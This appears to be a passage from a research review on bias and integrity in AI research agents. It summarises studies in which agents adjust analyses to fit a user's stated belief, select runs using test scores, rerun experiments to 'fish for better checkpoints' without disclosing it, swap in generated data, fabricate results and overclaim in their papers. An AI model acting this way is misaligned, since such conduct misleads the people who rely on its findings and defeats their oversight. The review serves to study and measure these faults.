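An agent's prior beliefs can come from its user as well as from its training. In the classifier example, the user might say they are convinced that blurring works, or ask for the analysis that best supports it. The photographs are the same either way, so the agent's findings about them should be too. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from the integrity to resist pressures that lead away from it. Researchers test integrity by giving agents the same data and question, varying the beliefs or wishes in the prompt, and comparing the findings.

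### Opposite beliefs, opposite findings

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, chose four questions on which human researchers disagree:

- Does immigration affect public support for the welfare state?
- Does coffee affect health?
- Does social media affect teenagers' mental health?
- Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index?

The researchers wrote two opposing personas for each question. On immigration and coffee, one persona expected a good effect and the other a bad one. On the other two questions, one persona believed in the effect and the other doubted it. Each persona was a short paragraph at the start of the prompt, followed by the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. They did not ask any agent to reach a particular result.

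The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each run had four steps:

1. The agent fits ten specifications and records the code, the results and its reasons.
2. It reviews the results, explains what it would change and fits ten more. It repeats this until it has completed ten rounds and has 100 specifications.
3. It chooses one of the 100 as its main finding.
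4. Another agent checks the chosen analysis and repairs its statistical tests where necessary, and an AI judge then passes or fails it.

With 20 agents per persona, this produced 160 reports, at about 15 minutes and $1.68 each. The results below come from the 137 that passed.

The agents' results on immigration can be compared with those of 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same survey data. Each team had estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates of pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 points on average. The gap between the two groups of agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. This is large compared with the median estimate, a fall of 0.17 points, across the 4,392 specifications that agents tried and the AI judge passed. The opposing personas also reached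 different findings on the other three questions.

The researchers chose how strongly to word the personas, and milder wording might have produced a smaller gap. The 72% therefore does not measure how biased agents are compared with people.

Beliefs had an even larger effect on statistical significance. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the 5% level. The two sides' average Z-statistics differed by 0.6 among the human teams and by 5.7 among the agents. A gap of 5.7 is wide enough for both sides to report significant effects in opposite directions.

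Miao and colleagues also ran the agents on shuffled data. They randomly reassigned the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any real link between immigration and support for welfare. Agents with opposing personas still reached opposing conclusions, 0.8 points apart. Since there was no real effect, the agents must have been choosing chance patterns that suited their personas.

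The gap on the real data also appeared when the researchers used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4, and when they told every agent to estimate the same quantity.

### How the belief enters the analysis

In the trace logs, agents with opposing personas produced nearly identical estimates on all four questions in the first round, before they had seen any results. The gap between their estimates grew over the ten rounds, and grew again when each agent chose its final specification.

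Miao and colleagues use this to split the final gap into two parts. The gap's growth from round 1 to round 10 is the effect of exploration, and its further increase at the final choice is the effect of selection. For example, if the average estimates were equal in round 1 and 0.8 points apart in round 10, and the chosen estimates were 2 points apart, exploration would account for 0.8 points and selection for 1.2. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on every question.

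An agent can measure immigration by stock (the share of residents born abroad) or by flow (recent migration). With other choices held equal, the odds of a positive estimate were about five times as high for specifications that used flows, and about one ninth as high for those that used stocks. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Since the two sides began with nearly the same estimates, they probably learned through exploration which measures favored their position.

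The agents also interpreted similar results differently. Two agents ran almost the same simple regression and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as "consistently negative". The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to compare each country with itself over time.

That is a sensible improvement, and specifications of this kind were somewhat less likely to give a positive result, so it was not a trick for getting one. The bias is in looking for a flaw only when the result is unwelcome, as in the one-sided search for bugs in the classifier example. Even when the extra check is justified, the agent should report that the simpler analysis gave a result in the opposite direction.

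### Why reviewers passed the reports

The AI judge, which used GPT-5.4, passed 86% of the 160 reports. Miao and colleagues also gave 40 of the reports to reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics, three per report. At least two of the three reviewers passed the report in 31 of the 40 cases (78%).

These reviews could not have detected selection, because the reviewers saw a summary of the chosen specification but not the other 99, and their instructions said that choosing a different defensible measure is not a mistake. The pass rates show only that most of the chosen analyses were defensible when considered alone. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the m-value, that measures how extreme a reported result is among the defensible ones.

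It's also uncertain how well the AI judge removed flawed analyses. It agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. Two judges who independently pass 86% and 78% of reports would agree on about 70% by chance. The AI judge may therefore have failed different reports than people would have. If so, flawed analyses could account for some of the gap between the personas.

### The same question with little effect of belief

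Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave agents the same immigration question and found almost no effect of a stated belief. They used newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and ran each agent 20 times under each of three prompts:

- The neutral prompt described the task and the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.
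- The belief prompt also described the agent as a social scientist who believes the hypothesis and favours tougher immigration laws.
- The request prompt asked the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis.

Each agent had to write a plan before running any analysis, carry it out as written and report all its models. It then gave a verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis. The number of runs that ended in a verdict of support was:

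| Agent | Neutral | Belief | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The small increases under the belief prompt could easily be chance. The average effect hardly changed for either agent, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief. The human teams most opposed to immigration averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for those with neutral views.

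There is little evidence that the stated belief had any consistent effect on the agents' methods, although Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that it did change them. Claude Code included Italy in its sample 37.5 percentage points more often, for example, and Codex was 28 points more likely to control for stable differences between countries and between years. But none of these individual changes was statistically detectable, and with 20 runs per prompt and 193 recorded choices, a few differences this large could arise by chance. The changes in the two agents' choices were also uncorrelated.

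### The same estimates with a different verdict

The request prompt raised Claude Code's rate of support from 10% to 90%, while its estimates changed much less. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, an increase that could be due to chance.

An agent's verdict can change even when its estimates don't, because each run produces many estimates. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code reported about 53 per run, most of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. Suppose an agent has 18 main estimates, of which 16 are negative but only three significantly so. The data support the hypothesis if the agent's rule only requires most estimates to be negative, but not if it requires significant negative effects for at least four of the six survey questions.

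In some runs, the agent changed the rule in this way. In one run under the request prompt, Claude Code adopted a new rule after seeing that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. In another, the main test Claude Code had planned was not significant, so the agent relied on a count of estimates instead.

Alizadeh and colleagues say that the main cause was a lack of rules. Eleven of Claude Code's 20 neutral plans contained an explicit rule for reaching a verdict, compared with eight under the request prompt. But their figures imply that this explains little of the change:

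| Verdicts of support from Claude Code | Plan had a rule | Plan had no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0 of 11 | 2 of 9 |
| Request prompt | 6 to 8 of 8 | 10 to 12 of 12 |

Under the request prompt, Claude Code usually found support whether or not its plan had a rule. It gave 16 more verdicts of support than in the neutral row, but the three additional plans without a rule would have added less than one if the rates in that row had stayed the same.

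A more important change may be that Claude Code mostly stopped using the rules in its plan. Ten of its 20 conclusions under the neutral prompt quoted one of these rules, but only two did under the request prompt. Writing down a rule in advance gives little protection if the agent can ignore it later.

Codex was much less affected. The share of its estimates that were significantly positive fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, and Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the request did not steer its choice of specifications. But an agent trying to comply would also be expected to produce fewer results contrary to the request. The drop could be chance, so it does not show whether the request influenced Codex.

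### Why the two studies disagree

The two immigration studies differ in several ways that could explain why the stated belief mattered in only one of them:

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as a check | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Prompts compared | For and against immigration | Against immigration and neutral |
| Belief | Strongly worded, with a reminder every round | In the opening of the prompt |
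| Planning | Ten rounds, with earlier results visible | One plan, written before any analysis |
| Findings compared | One specification chosen from 100 | All estimates, plus a verdict |

The results conflict less than they seem to. In Miao and colleagues' study, too, a stated belief had almost no effect in the first round, before the agents had seen any results. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents made most of their decisions before seeing any results, and the researchers then averaged all the estimates, so the agents could not choose which one to report. Both studies suggest that a stated belief has little effect on an analysis planned in advance, and that the risk of bias comes when an agent can revise its analysis or choose a result after seeing the data. The verdict was the main choice that Alizadeh and colleagues let agents make after seeing the data, and the request affected it most.

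The wording probably mattered too. Miao and colleagues describe their prompts as stating only a belief, but the pro-immigration prompt, for example, also described the agent as approaching its analysis from that perspective and trusting its own judgment about which findings were most credible. The instructions also told the agent to recall its perspective at the start of each round. An agent could reasonably take this as a request to argue for one side. Alizadeh and colleagues' instructions discouraged one-sided analysis by telling agents not to tune results and mentioning that an earlier study had found no general effect.

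Comparing opposing personas also makes an effect easier to detect. If the two personas move the estimates one point from neutral in opposite directions, their estimates differ by two points from each other but by only one from those under the neutral prompt.

The newer models may also be harder to influence. The gap in Miao and colleagues' study appeared with models from both companies, not just Claude, but neither study used the other's models. Running one model with the same persona under both procedures would show how much the procedure matters. Changing one feature at a time, such as the reminders or the choice of a single result, would then show which features matter.

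### Stating a belief and asking for support

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, compared beliefs with requests on three other questions:

- Do football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin?
- Do AI tools make programmers slower?
- Do people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely?

The researchers ran four models from the Claude and Qwen families about 5,000 times in total. Every agent had to estimate the same quantity for a given question, but it chose its own methods and could see results as it worked. The agents were given one of five personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. The other two asked the agent to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis, one within normal practice and the other with open encouragement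 to p-hack.

Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible only modestly affected how often agents found support for it. The requests had a much larger effect. Agents found support more often with the persona that encouraged p-hacking than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the question about television news and 66 on the question about programmers.

This result agrees with Alizadeh and colleagues' finding that requests matter more than beliefs. It also suggests that a mild statement of belief needn't have a large effect, even when the agent sees results during the analysis. The large gap that Miao and colleagues found may have required the strong wording, the repeated reminders or the choice among 100 specifications.

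An AI judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the full record of each run and rejected those with invalid methods or invented results. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs with the neutral and belief personas, but 53% and 57% of runs with the two personas that made requests. Removing the rejected runs reduced the differences in support but did not eliminate them. The judge can therefore catch some of the methods agents use to satisfy a request, but agents can also satisfy a request with an analysis that passes the judge's review.

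### When agents refuse

Agents sometimes refuse to p-hack. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using four published papers with null results. According to a summary on PyPI, the public index of Python software, both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct.

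Different wording can avoid such refusals. According to Miao and colleagues, this study and the one by Bertran and colleagues show that explicit prompting can make agents inflate their estimates, while suggesting a direction has a modest effect. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, the request presented the search as a choice among defensible approaches, and Claude Code found support in 18 of 20 runs. Agents may recognise misconduct when a user openly asks for it but miss it when the request sounds like ordinary research advice. Requests of the second kind are probably more common, since many users who want a particular result do not think of themselves as p-hacking.

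### When the right answer is that there is no answer

The immigration studies can't show which verdict is correct, because nobody knows the true effect. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with known answers. Agents received the data and code from 54 published papers, with identifying details removed, and were asked to reproduce particular results. In 10 of the 221 tasks, essential data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to say so.

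The researchers then repeated the test with the original paper included, and once more with both the paper and a request to select results that matched it. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex three times in each condition. Average accuracy was:

| | Data and code only | With the paper | With the paper and the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
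| Codex, all tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Claude Code, impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, impossible tasks | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents went wrong on the impossible tasks, they tended to present numbers from the paper as reproduced results, which is fabrication rather than bias.

Alizadeh and colleagues say that the request lowered both agents' accuracy on these tasks, from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. However, the 100% comes from runs without the paper and the 90% from runs with it. Compared with the runs with the paper, Codex's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points after the request, while Claude Code's rose by about 7. Claude Code's accuracy fell because it saw the published answer, and the request did not lower it further. All these differences are imprecise because there were only ten impossible tasks.

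The request also reduced how often Codex failed to produce an answer, from 17.8% of tasks when it had only the data and code to 0.5% when it also had the paper and the request. The pressure to match the paper seems to have made it keep working through errors in the code, though this persistence does harm when no answer exists.

It is hard to say which agent resists such requests better. Claude Code was much more compliant than Codex in the immigration study, but here the request affected only Codex.

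### The user's bias and the agent's own

These experiments mostly measure bias that comes from the user. This bias changes direction when the user's belief changes and disappears when the belief is left out of the prompt. An agent's own bias would appear even with a neutral prompt and would push findings in the same direction for every user.

The neutral runs in the immigration study show little sign of such a bias in the verdicts. Claude Code found support in 10% of them and Codex in 15%, compared with 8 of 72 human teams, or 11%. But Claude Code's estimates were more one-sided than people's. Among its models, 19.3% gave significantly negative effects and 3.8% significantly positive ones, compared with 22.1% and 19.4% for a sample of 20 human teams. This could reflect a bias against finding positive effects or a difference in method. Claude Code usually put the stock and flow of immigrants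 into the same model as joint main measures, which none of the sampled teams did.

Bertran and colleagues found that different models given the same persona could reach quite different rates of support on the questions about referees and programmers. At least some models therefore affect the results independently of the persona, but this could be due to a difference in skill or habits rather than a preference for one answer.

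A better test would give neutral agents many shuffled datasets in which the true effect is zero. An unbiased agent's reported effects should average close to zero. If the agents' reported effects were consistently negative, the bias would have to come from the agents or their procedure.

A belief can also enter an agent's prompt through the agent's own notes. An agent that proposes blurring may write that blurring should help, and the scaffold may then pass that note back to it in every round. This resembles the repeated reminders in Miao and colleagues' study, so an agent's own hypothesis might influence its analysis as a persona does. None of these experiments tested this, but researchers could do so by giving agents the same results and the same next decision, with and without the earlier notes favouring the hypothesis.

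## Do agents keep the good results and drop the bad ones?

An AI-scientist system usually runs far more experiments than its paper describes. In current systems, a language model often reads the results of several runs and chooses which one to take forward. It can choose the run with the soundest evidence, or the one that looks best and leave the rest in the trace log.

### How a system picks the winning run

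Machine-learning researchers normally split their data into training, validation and test sets. In the classifier example, the classifier learns from the training photographs, and the agent compares versions of it on the validation photographs. The agent should use the test photographs only once, after picking a version, to measure how well that version handles photographs that weren't used to choose it. If the agent also uses test scores to pick the winner, the winner's score is inflated by any luck that helped it win.

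Both systems that Luo and colleagues examined break this rule because the results they use to choose the best run include test scores. Agent Laboratory gives each run a mark between 0 and 1 based on its plan, code and results, then builds on the run with the highest mark. The AI Scientist v2 compares a set of runs and picks the most promising.

This is a fault of design, and the developers could fix it by hiding the test scores from the model that makes the choice.

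### Swapping the test scores

To find out how much the test scores matter, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects from each system, all on their invented task with coloured shapes. From each project's logs they took five runs that had the same ranking on training, validation and test accuracy. They then made a second version of each set in which they reversed the test scores, so that the run with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Each system chose from each set ten times, which gives 200 trials per condition:

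| Rank of the chosen run in training and validation | AI Scientist v2, real scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed | Agent Laboratory, real scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

If a system ignored the test scores, its numbers in the two columns would be about the same. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the run with the worst training and validation results when the test scores were real, but it chose that run almost half the time when they were altered. A researcher should suspect a bug when a run does badly in training and validation but best on the test set.

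Agent Laboratory reacted less. It still chose the best run more often than any other. It chose the worst run 10% of the time, but that is only 20 trials, and two of the 20 projects could have produced all of them. The fall from 78.5% to 43.5% is harder to dismiss because it must have involved at least seven projects.

The experiment shows that the test scores influence which run the picker chooses, but not how much this inflates the results in a typical paper. Validation and test scores usually agree, in which case the picker would choose the same run without seeing the test scores. The inflation also depends on the size of the test set. With 10,000 test examples, as in this experiment, an accuracy of about 80% has a sampling error of 0.4 points, so the best of five equally good runs would score at most about 0.5 points above their average. With 500 test examples, the difference could be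 about 2 points.

Selecting on test scores can do more damage when a run scores well because of a mistake. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so no valid method could score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. Luo and colleagues found that it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. A selection step that rewards test accuracy would choose such a run over a sound one.

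### Choosing the metric

An agent can also make its results look better by choosing how to measure them. Luo and colleagues tested this with two invented metrics, neither of which is a better measure of success than the other. Shape-weighted accuracy weights each sequence by its number of different shapes, so a sequence with four shapes counts four times as much as a sequence with one. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same for colours.

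The experimenters then made the two metrics disagree. In half the runs, they flipped 30% of the test labels for sequences with all four shapes, which lowered the shape-weighted score more. In the other half, they did the same for sequences with all four colours. For a simple baseline method, the gap between the metrics was 3.4 points in the first case and 5.0 points in the second. An agent that cherry-picks would report only whichever score was higher.

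Agent Laboratory's choice of metrics depended mostly on which one the prompt listed first. When shape-weighted accuracy came first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower score. Its logs show that it chose the metric while planning, before it had any results. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs and only shape-weighted accuracy in the other three. Shape-weighted accuracy was the higher score in those three runs, which is consistent with cherry-picking. But the difference between three of the ten runs in which it was higher and none of the ten in which it was lower could easily be chance.

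The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs and only the less flattering one in two runs. In the other 16, it replaced both with something else, such as its training loss or a metric of its own. Luo and colleagues conclude that the systems chose metrics arbitrarily but did not deliberately misuse them. That conclusion is less secure for those 16 runs, because the experiment could not show whether the substitutes made the results look better.

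### Agents that fish for a better score

In the swap experiment, the scaffold showed the picker the test scores. In one example from *InnovationEval*, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI, the agents themselves went looking for lucky results. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither agent had seen.

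Neither agent came close, and when they failed to make progress, both repeatedly started near-identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely raise their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

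The effect on the findings was large. Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its technique had produced none. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain from the human method. Epoch put the figure at 15% after excluding the part that fell outside the task and accounting for how much the technique slowed training.

Owen and Bye call the reruns likely reward hacking, but say it is unclear how much they reflect intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The evidence comes from a single research task, in which the agents had to beat a strong baseline. It shows that current agents sometimes knowingly keep good results and drop bad ones, but not how often.

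Prime Intellect, an AI company, had the same problem when it used agents to try to speed up the training of a small language model. In earlier runs, models had passed the statistical test by manipulating the number of samples. The company then required the average of eight runs to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would reach about once in a thousand attempts. It also had a language model audit every run hourly, and the company had found no cheating after hundreds of reports. The eight-run rule probably helped, though the company also expected the best models not to cheat this way.

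### Agents that gave up their attractive claims

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a simple bias towards good results. In its method, called shadow evaluation, an agent works on the main question of a good but unpublished paper, and that paper's own authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

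Two such evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. One research question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs, and could send drafts to several AI reviewers.

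Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators. Of the eleven who answered the question, seven expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick, and four expected them to misreport or lie about whether an experiment had worked.

The review of the logs and code found no sign that the agents kept good results and dropped bad ones. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results contradicted them. In the persona project, the agent planned to report as its headline finding that trained traits carry over to behaviours outside the training, but gave this up after an early test showed no effect. It later compared its method with a rival one on an equal training budget, and the result overturned the claim in its paper at the time. With a day left, it used nine hours of computing to try a new method, which also failed, and recorded the failure.

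Helper agents misrepresented or invented results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. It also provided code to reproduce every result in the paper.

This is strong evidence that the agents did not hide bad results, because the reviewers read the raw records as well as the papers. It doesn't rule out every kind of post-hoc selection. David Africa, one of the expert graders, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", and objected that the five main traits in the persona study looked hand-picked. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers. That reviewer recommended accepting early drafts while the others were far more critical, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

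### When a negative result comes too soon

The research was weak even though it was reported honestly. The graders gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the paper on changing data 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way, which might have made them harsher. But the agents' own review step also never recommended accepting either paper.

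A central problem was that the agents drew firm negative conclusions from weak tests. In the project on changing data, the agent rejected all six approaches it considered within the first fourteen hours of its original five days. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's own reviewer had already objected that a null result for six hand-designed statistics does not show that there is nothing to find.

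In the classifier example, suppose blurring really does raise accuracy by 1 point, and the accuracy of a single run has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the agent trains once with blurring and once without, the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, so it has to exceed about 2.8 points to be significant at the 5% level. The chance of that is only about 11%. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test, and they call a test with low power underpowered. With sixteen runs of each kind, the power would be about 81%.

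If the agent has six ideas that would each add 1 point, and gives each idea one such test, the chance that all six tests miss significance is 0.89^6, or about 50%. The agent could then truthfully report that it tried six ideas and found no significant effect. But it would be wrong to conclude that the ideas don't work, because a measured difference of zero from one pair of runs is compatible with anything from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.8.

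When an agent runs many weak tests, keeping the best result produces false discoveries, and treating every failure as conclusive leads it to abandon good ideas. The agents in the shadow evaluations started with their most ambitious idea and moved on to more modest ones as each failed, so weak tests eliminated the best ideas first.

Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of resources doesn't explain the weak tests. When reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents usually narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of running a better experiment. Kirgis and colleagues note that they required a paper and gave the agents no way to abstain, which may have pushed the second agent towards writing about a negative result.

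Some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was similar to reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed, because they reserve that term for earning a paper a high score with an attractive but unsupported result. The distinction is reasonable, but their finding of no significant reward hacking therefore does not rule out another bias, in which an agent stops testing as soon as it has a conclusion it can defend.

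The graders' verdicts may not apply to the newest models. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design experiments and draw conclusions from them while a separate agent wrote the code. On eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human expert attempts with about 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model that plans experiments this well should run fewer uninformative ones. But these tasks have scores, so the result is weaker evidence about when a model gives up on a question without a score.

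### What 800 research runs show

Two shadow evaluations are too few to show how common either fault is. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger sample. The researchers built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields, giving agents the background and the open problem but not the findings. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task once. An AI judge then searched the logs, code, data and reports of all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure, which human experts had defined by reading earlier examples.

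In one case of a premature negative conclusion, an agent using MiniMax-M3 tested a method that lets a robot pick objects out of bins. It had no GPU, so it shrank the images from 4056 × 3040 pixels to 64 × 64 and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of 139. Its version failed on all 50 test bins, while the published method succeeds 82% to 91% of the time. The agent listed the smaller images and shorter training as reasons for the gap, but still concluded that the hypothesis was "falsified in its strong form".

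The overall counts, however, point mostly towards good news:

| Failure | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a serious flaw in its own work and reports the conclusion anyway | 82.5% |
| It exaggerates its findings and conceals negative results or failed attempts | 78.1% |
| It omits critical limitations | 62.2% |
| It notes contrary evidence but leaves it out of its conclusions | 60.8% |

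In one run, an agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the energy use of heating and cooling systems. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the neural network had learned so little that it did only slightly better than always predicting the average. The agent noticed this and wrote in its review that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable". It didn't retrain the network, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

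The 78.1% probably overestimates how often agents hide bad results. The judge found almost 16 kinds of failure per run. It had to write about every stage of the research, and a quality check sent back analyses that were too thin, which may have led it to report more faults. When experts labelled 50 of the runs themselves, about 85% of the failures the judge had identified matched theirs, but Fei and colleagues don't give separate figures for each kind. The category also covers exaggeration as well as concealment, and can include agents that overstate a negative result. The bin-picking case is classed under poor planning instead, and there is no count of how often agents declared a hypothesis false after a test that was too weak.

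Both studies included Claude Opus 4.8. In the larger study, it had the fewest failures of the eight combinations, but overclaiming was still among its ten most frequent. The people who read its logs in the shadow evaluations found nothing hidden, but they were looking for concealed or misrepresented experiments, which is a narrower fault than exaggeration. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had several outside reviewers and instructions to double-check results, while those in the larger study reviewed their own work.

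### A pull towards good news or towards a clean story?

Language models favour positive claims even before any experiment runs. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, describes a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that there is no effect, unless asked to, while people do so more freely. An agent that only predicts effects can still report that they failed to appear. But it will rarely design a study to show convincingly that an effect is absent or very small, which takes much more data than a quick check of a new idea.

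After the results are in, the direction of an agent's bias seems to depend on what the task rewards. The most telling case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which behaved in opposite ways in two evaluations. In *InnovationEval*, where it had a baseline to beat, it fished for a better score and didn't disclose it. When Kirgis and colleagues ran it in OpenAI's Codex on the question about changing data, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, although its experiments were again too small. These are single runs on different tasks, so the contrast is suggestive at best, but a general preference for positive results would not predict it.

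A plausible explanation is that agents move towards whatever will count as finished work. That is the best run when success means a higher number, but it may be a modest negative claim with many caveats when a paper has to survive criticism, because such a claim gives reviewers less to attack. The persona agent also settled on its method too early. After the first of its three planned methods gave some basic positive results, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours, although it had planned to spend 36 to 48.

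In all these cases, the agents avoided saying that the evidence so far can't settle the question. Zhang and Li's agents often did the same when their gene data lacked the evidence they needed, though less often when the questions offered "insufficient data" as an option.

There is stronger evidence that agents favour positive results than that they favour any tidy conclusion, including a negative one. The evidence that they favour positive results comes from a controlled experiment, transcripts in which agents admit to fishing, and a high count of overclaiming across 800 runs. The evidence for the broader tendency is limited to three runs in the shadow evaluations and the bin-picking case, and nobody has measured how often agents reach a false negative on questions with a known answer.

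False negatives may still do lasting harm, because people are less likely to discover them. If an agent reports that blurring adds 2 points when it adds nothing, the next person to use it will probably notice. If the agent reports that blurring doesn't work when it does, other researchers have little reason to try it again, and an agent that reads the report may rule the idea out.

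## Do agents' papers match the experiments behind them?

An agent may write a paper that misdescribes its experiment. For example, it may write that it trained a classifier on all the photographs in a dataset when it used only a tenth of them, or report the score of one run as the average of ten. Such errors make a finding unreliable, but they are bias only if they tend to favour one conclusion. This problem is different from reporting only the best run, which an agent can still describe accurately.

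### Perfect scores on faulty labels

In one experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, which limited valid methods to about 80% or 70% accuracy. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three runs and 97.48% in a fourth, so those scores could not have come from a valid method.

The system had not trained on the test data, but in these four runs and one other it had replaced the supplied data with either a smaller sample or data it had generated. A smaller sample is unlikely to explain a perfect score, because the supplied data contained flipped labels and even a sample of 50 sequences would have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of containing none. The perfect scores therefore probably came from generated data with clean labels.

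Agent Laboratory changed the data in two of its 20 runs. In one, it used only part of the dataset and scored 71%, just above the limit. In the other, it generated its own data to speed up prototyping and scored 66%. Neither paper mentioned the change. The AI Scientist v2's papers also sometimes left out such changes.

Luo and colleagues suspect that The AI Scientist v2's internal feedback favours quick solutions that score well. All five of its altered runs scored above the limit, but such a score would also lead an investigator to check the data. The 66% suggests that a system may also change the data for convenience, without making its result look better.

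### Invented results in 2025

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, found a cruder version of this problem when they ran Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten machine-learning research tasks. In eight of them, an AI judge found that the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data, not from the experiment. Chen, Xiong and colleagues found in the logs that this often happened after the code failed to run. The agent then generated plausible results and did not report the failure, even when instructed not to fabricate anything.

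The AI Scientist v2, running on o4-mini, did no better on the same tasks. Almost all of its ten papers contained faked results and described methods that its code did not implement. People confirmed the evidence for these faults, but they checked only what AI judges had flagged, so they could have missed others. The models in this study are much weaker than current ones, so it offers little evidence of how often agents invent results now.

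### Newer agents on unsolved problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested nine newer agents on 15 open research problems. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents had no time limit and had to submit a paper with their code and logs.

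An AI judge based on GPT-6 Astra then checked each submission against a list of integrity criteria, such as whether the reported numbers match the logs. It graded every submission four times, and a criterion counted as met if it passed at least three times. Only 21 of the 135 submissions met all their integrity criteria. The others had these problems, often several at once:

| Problem | Submissions |
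|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
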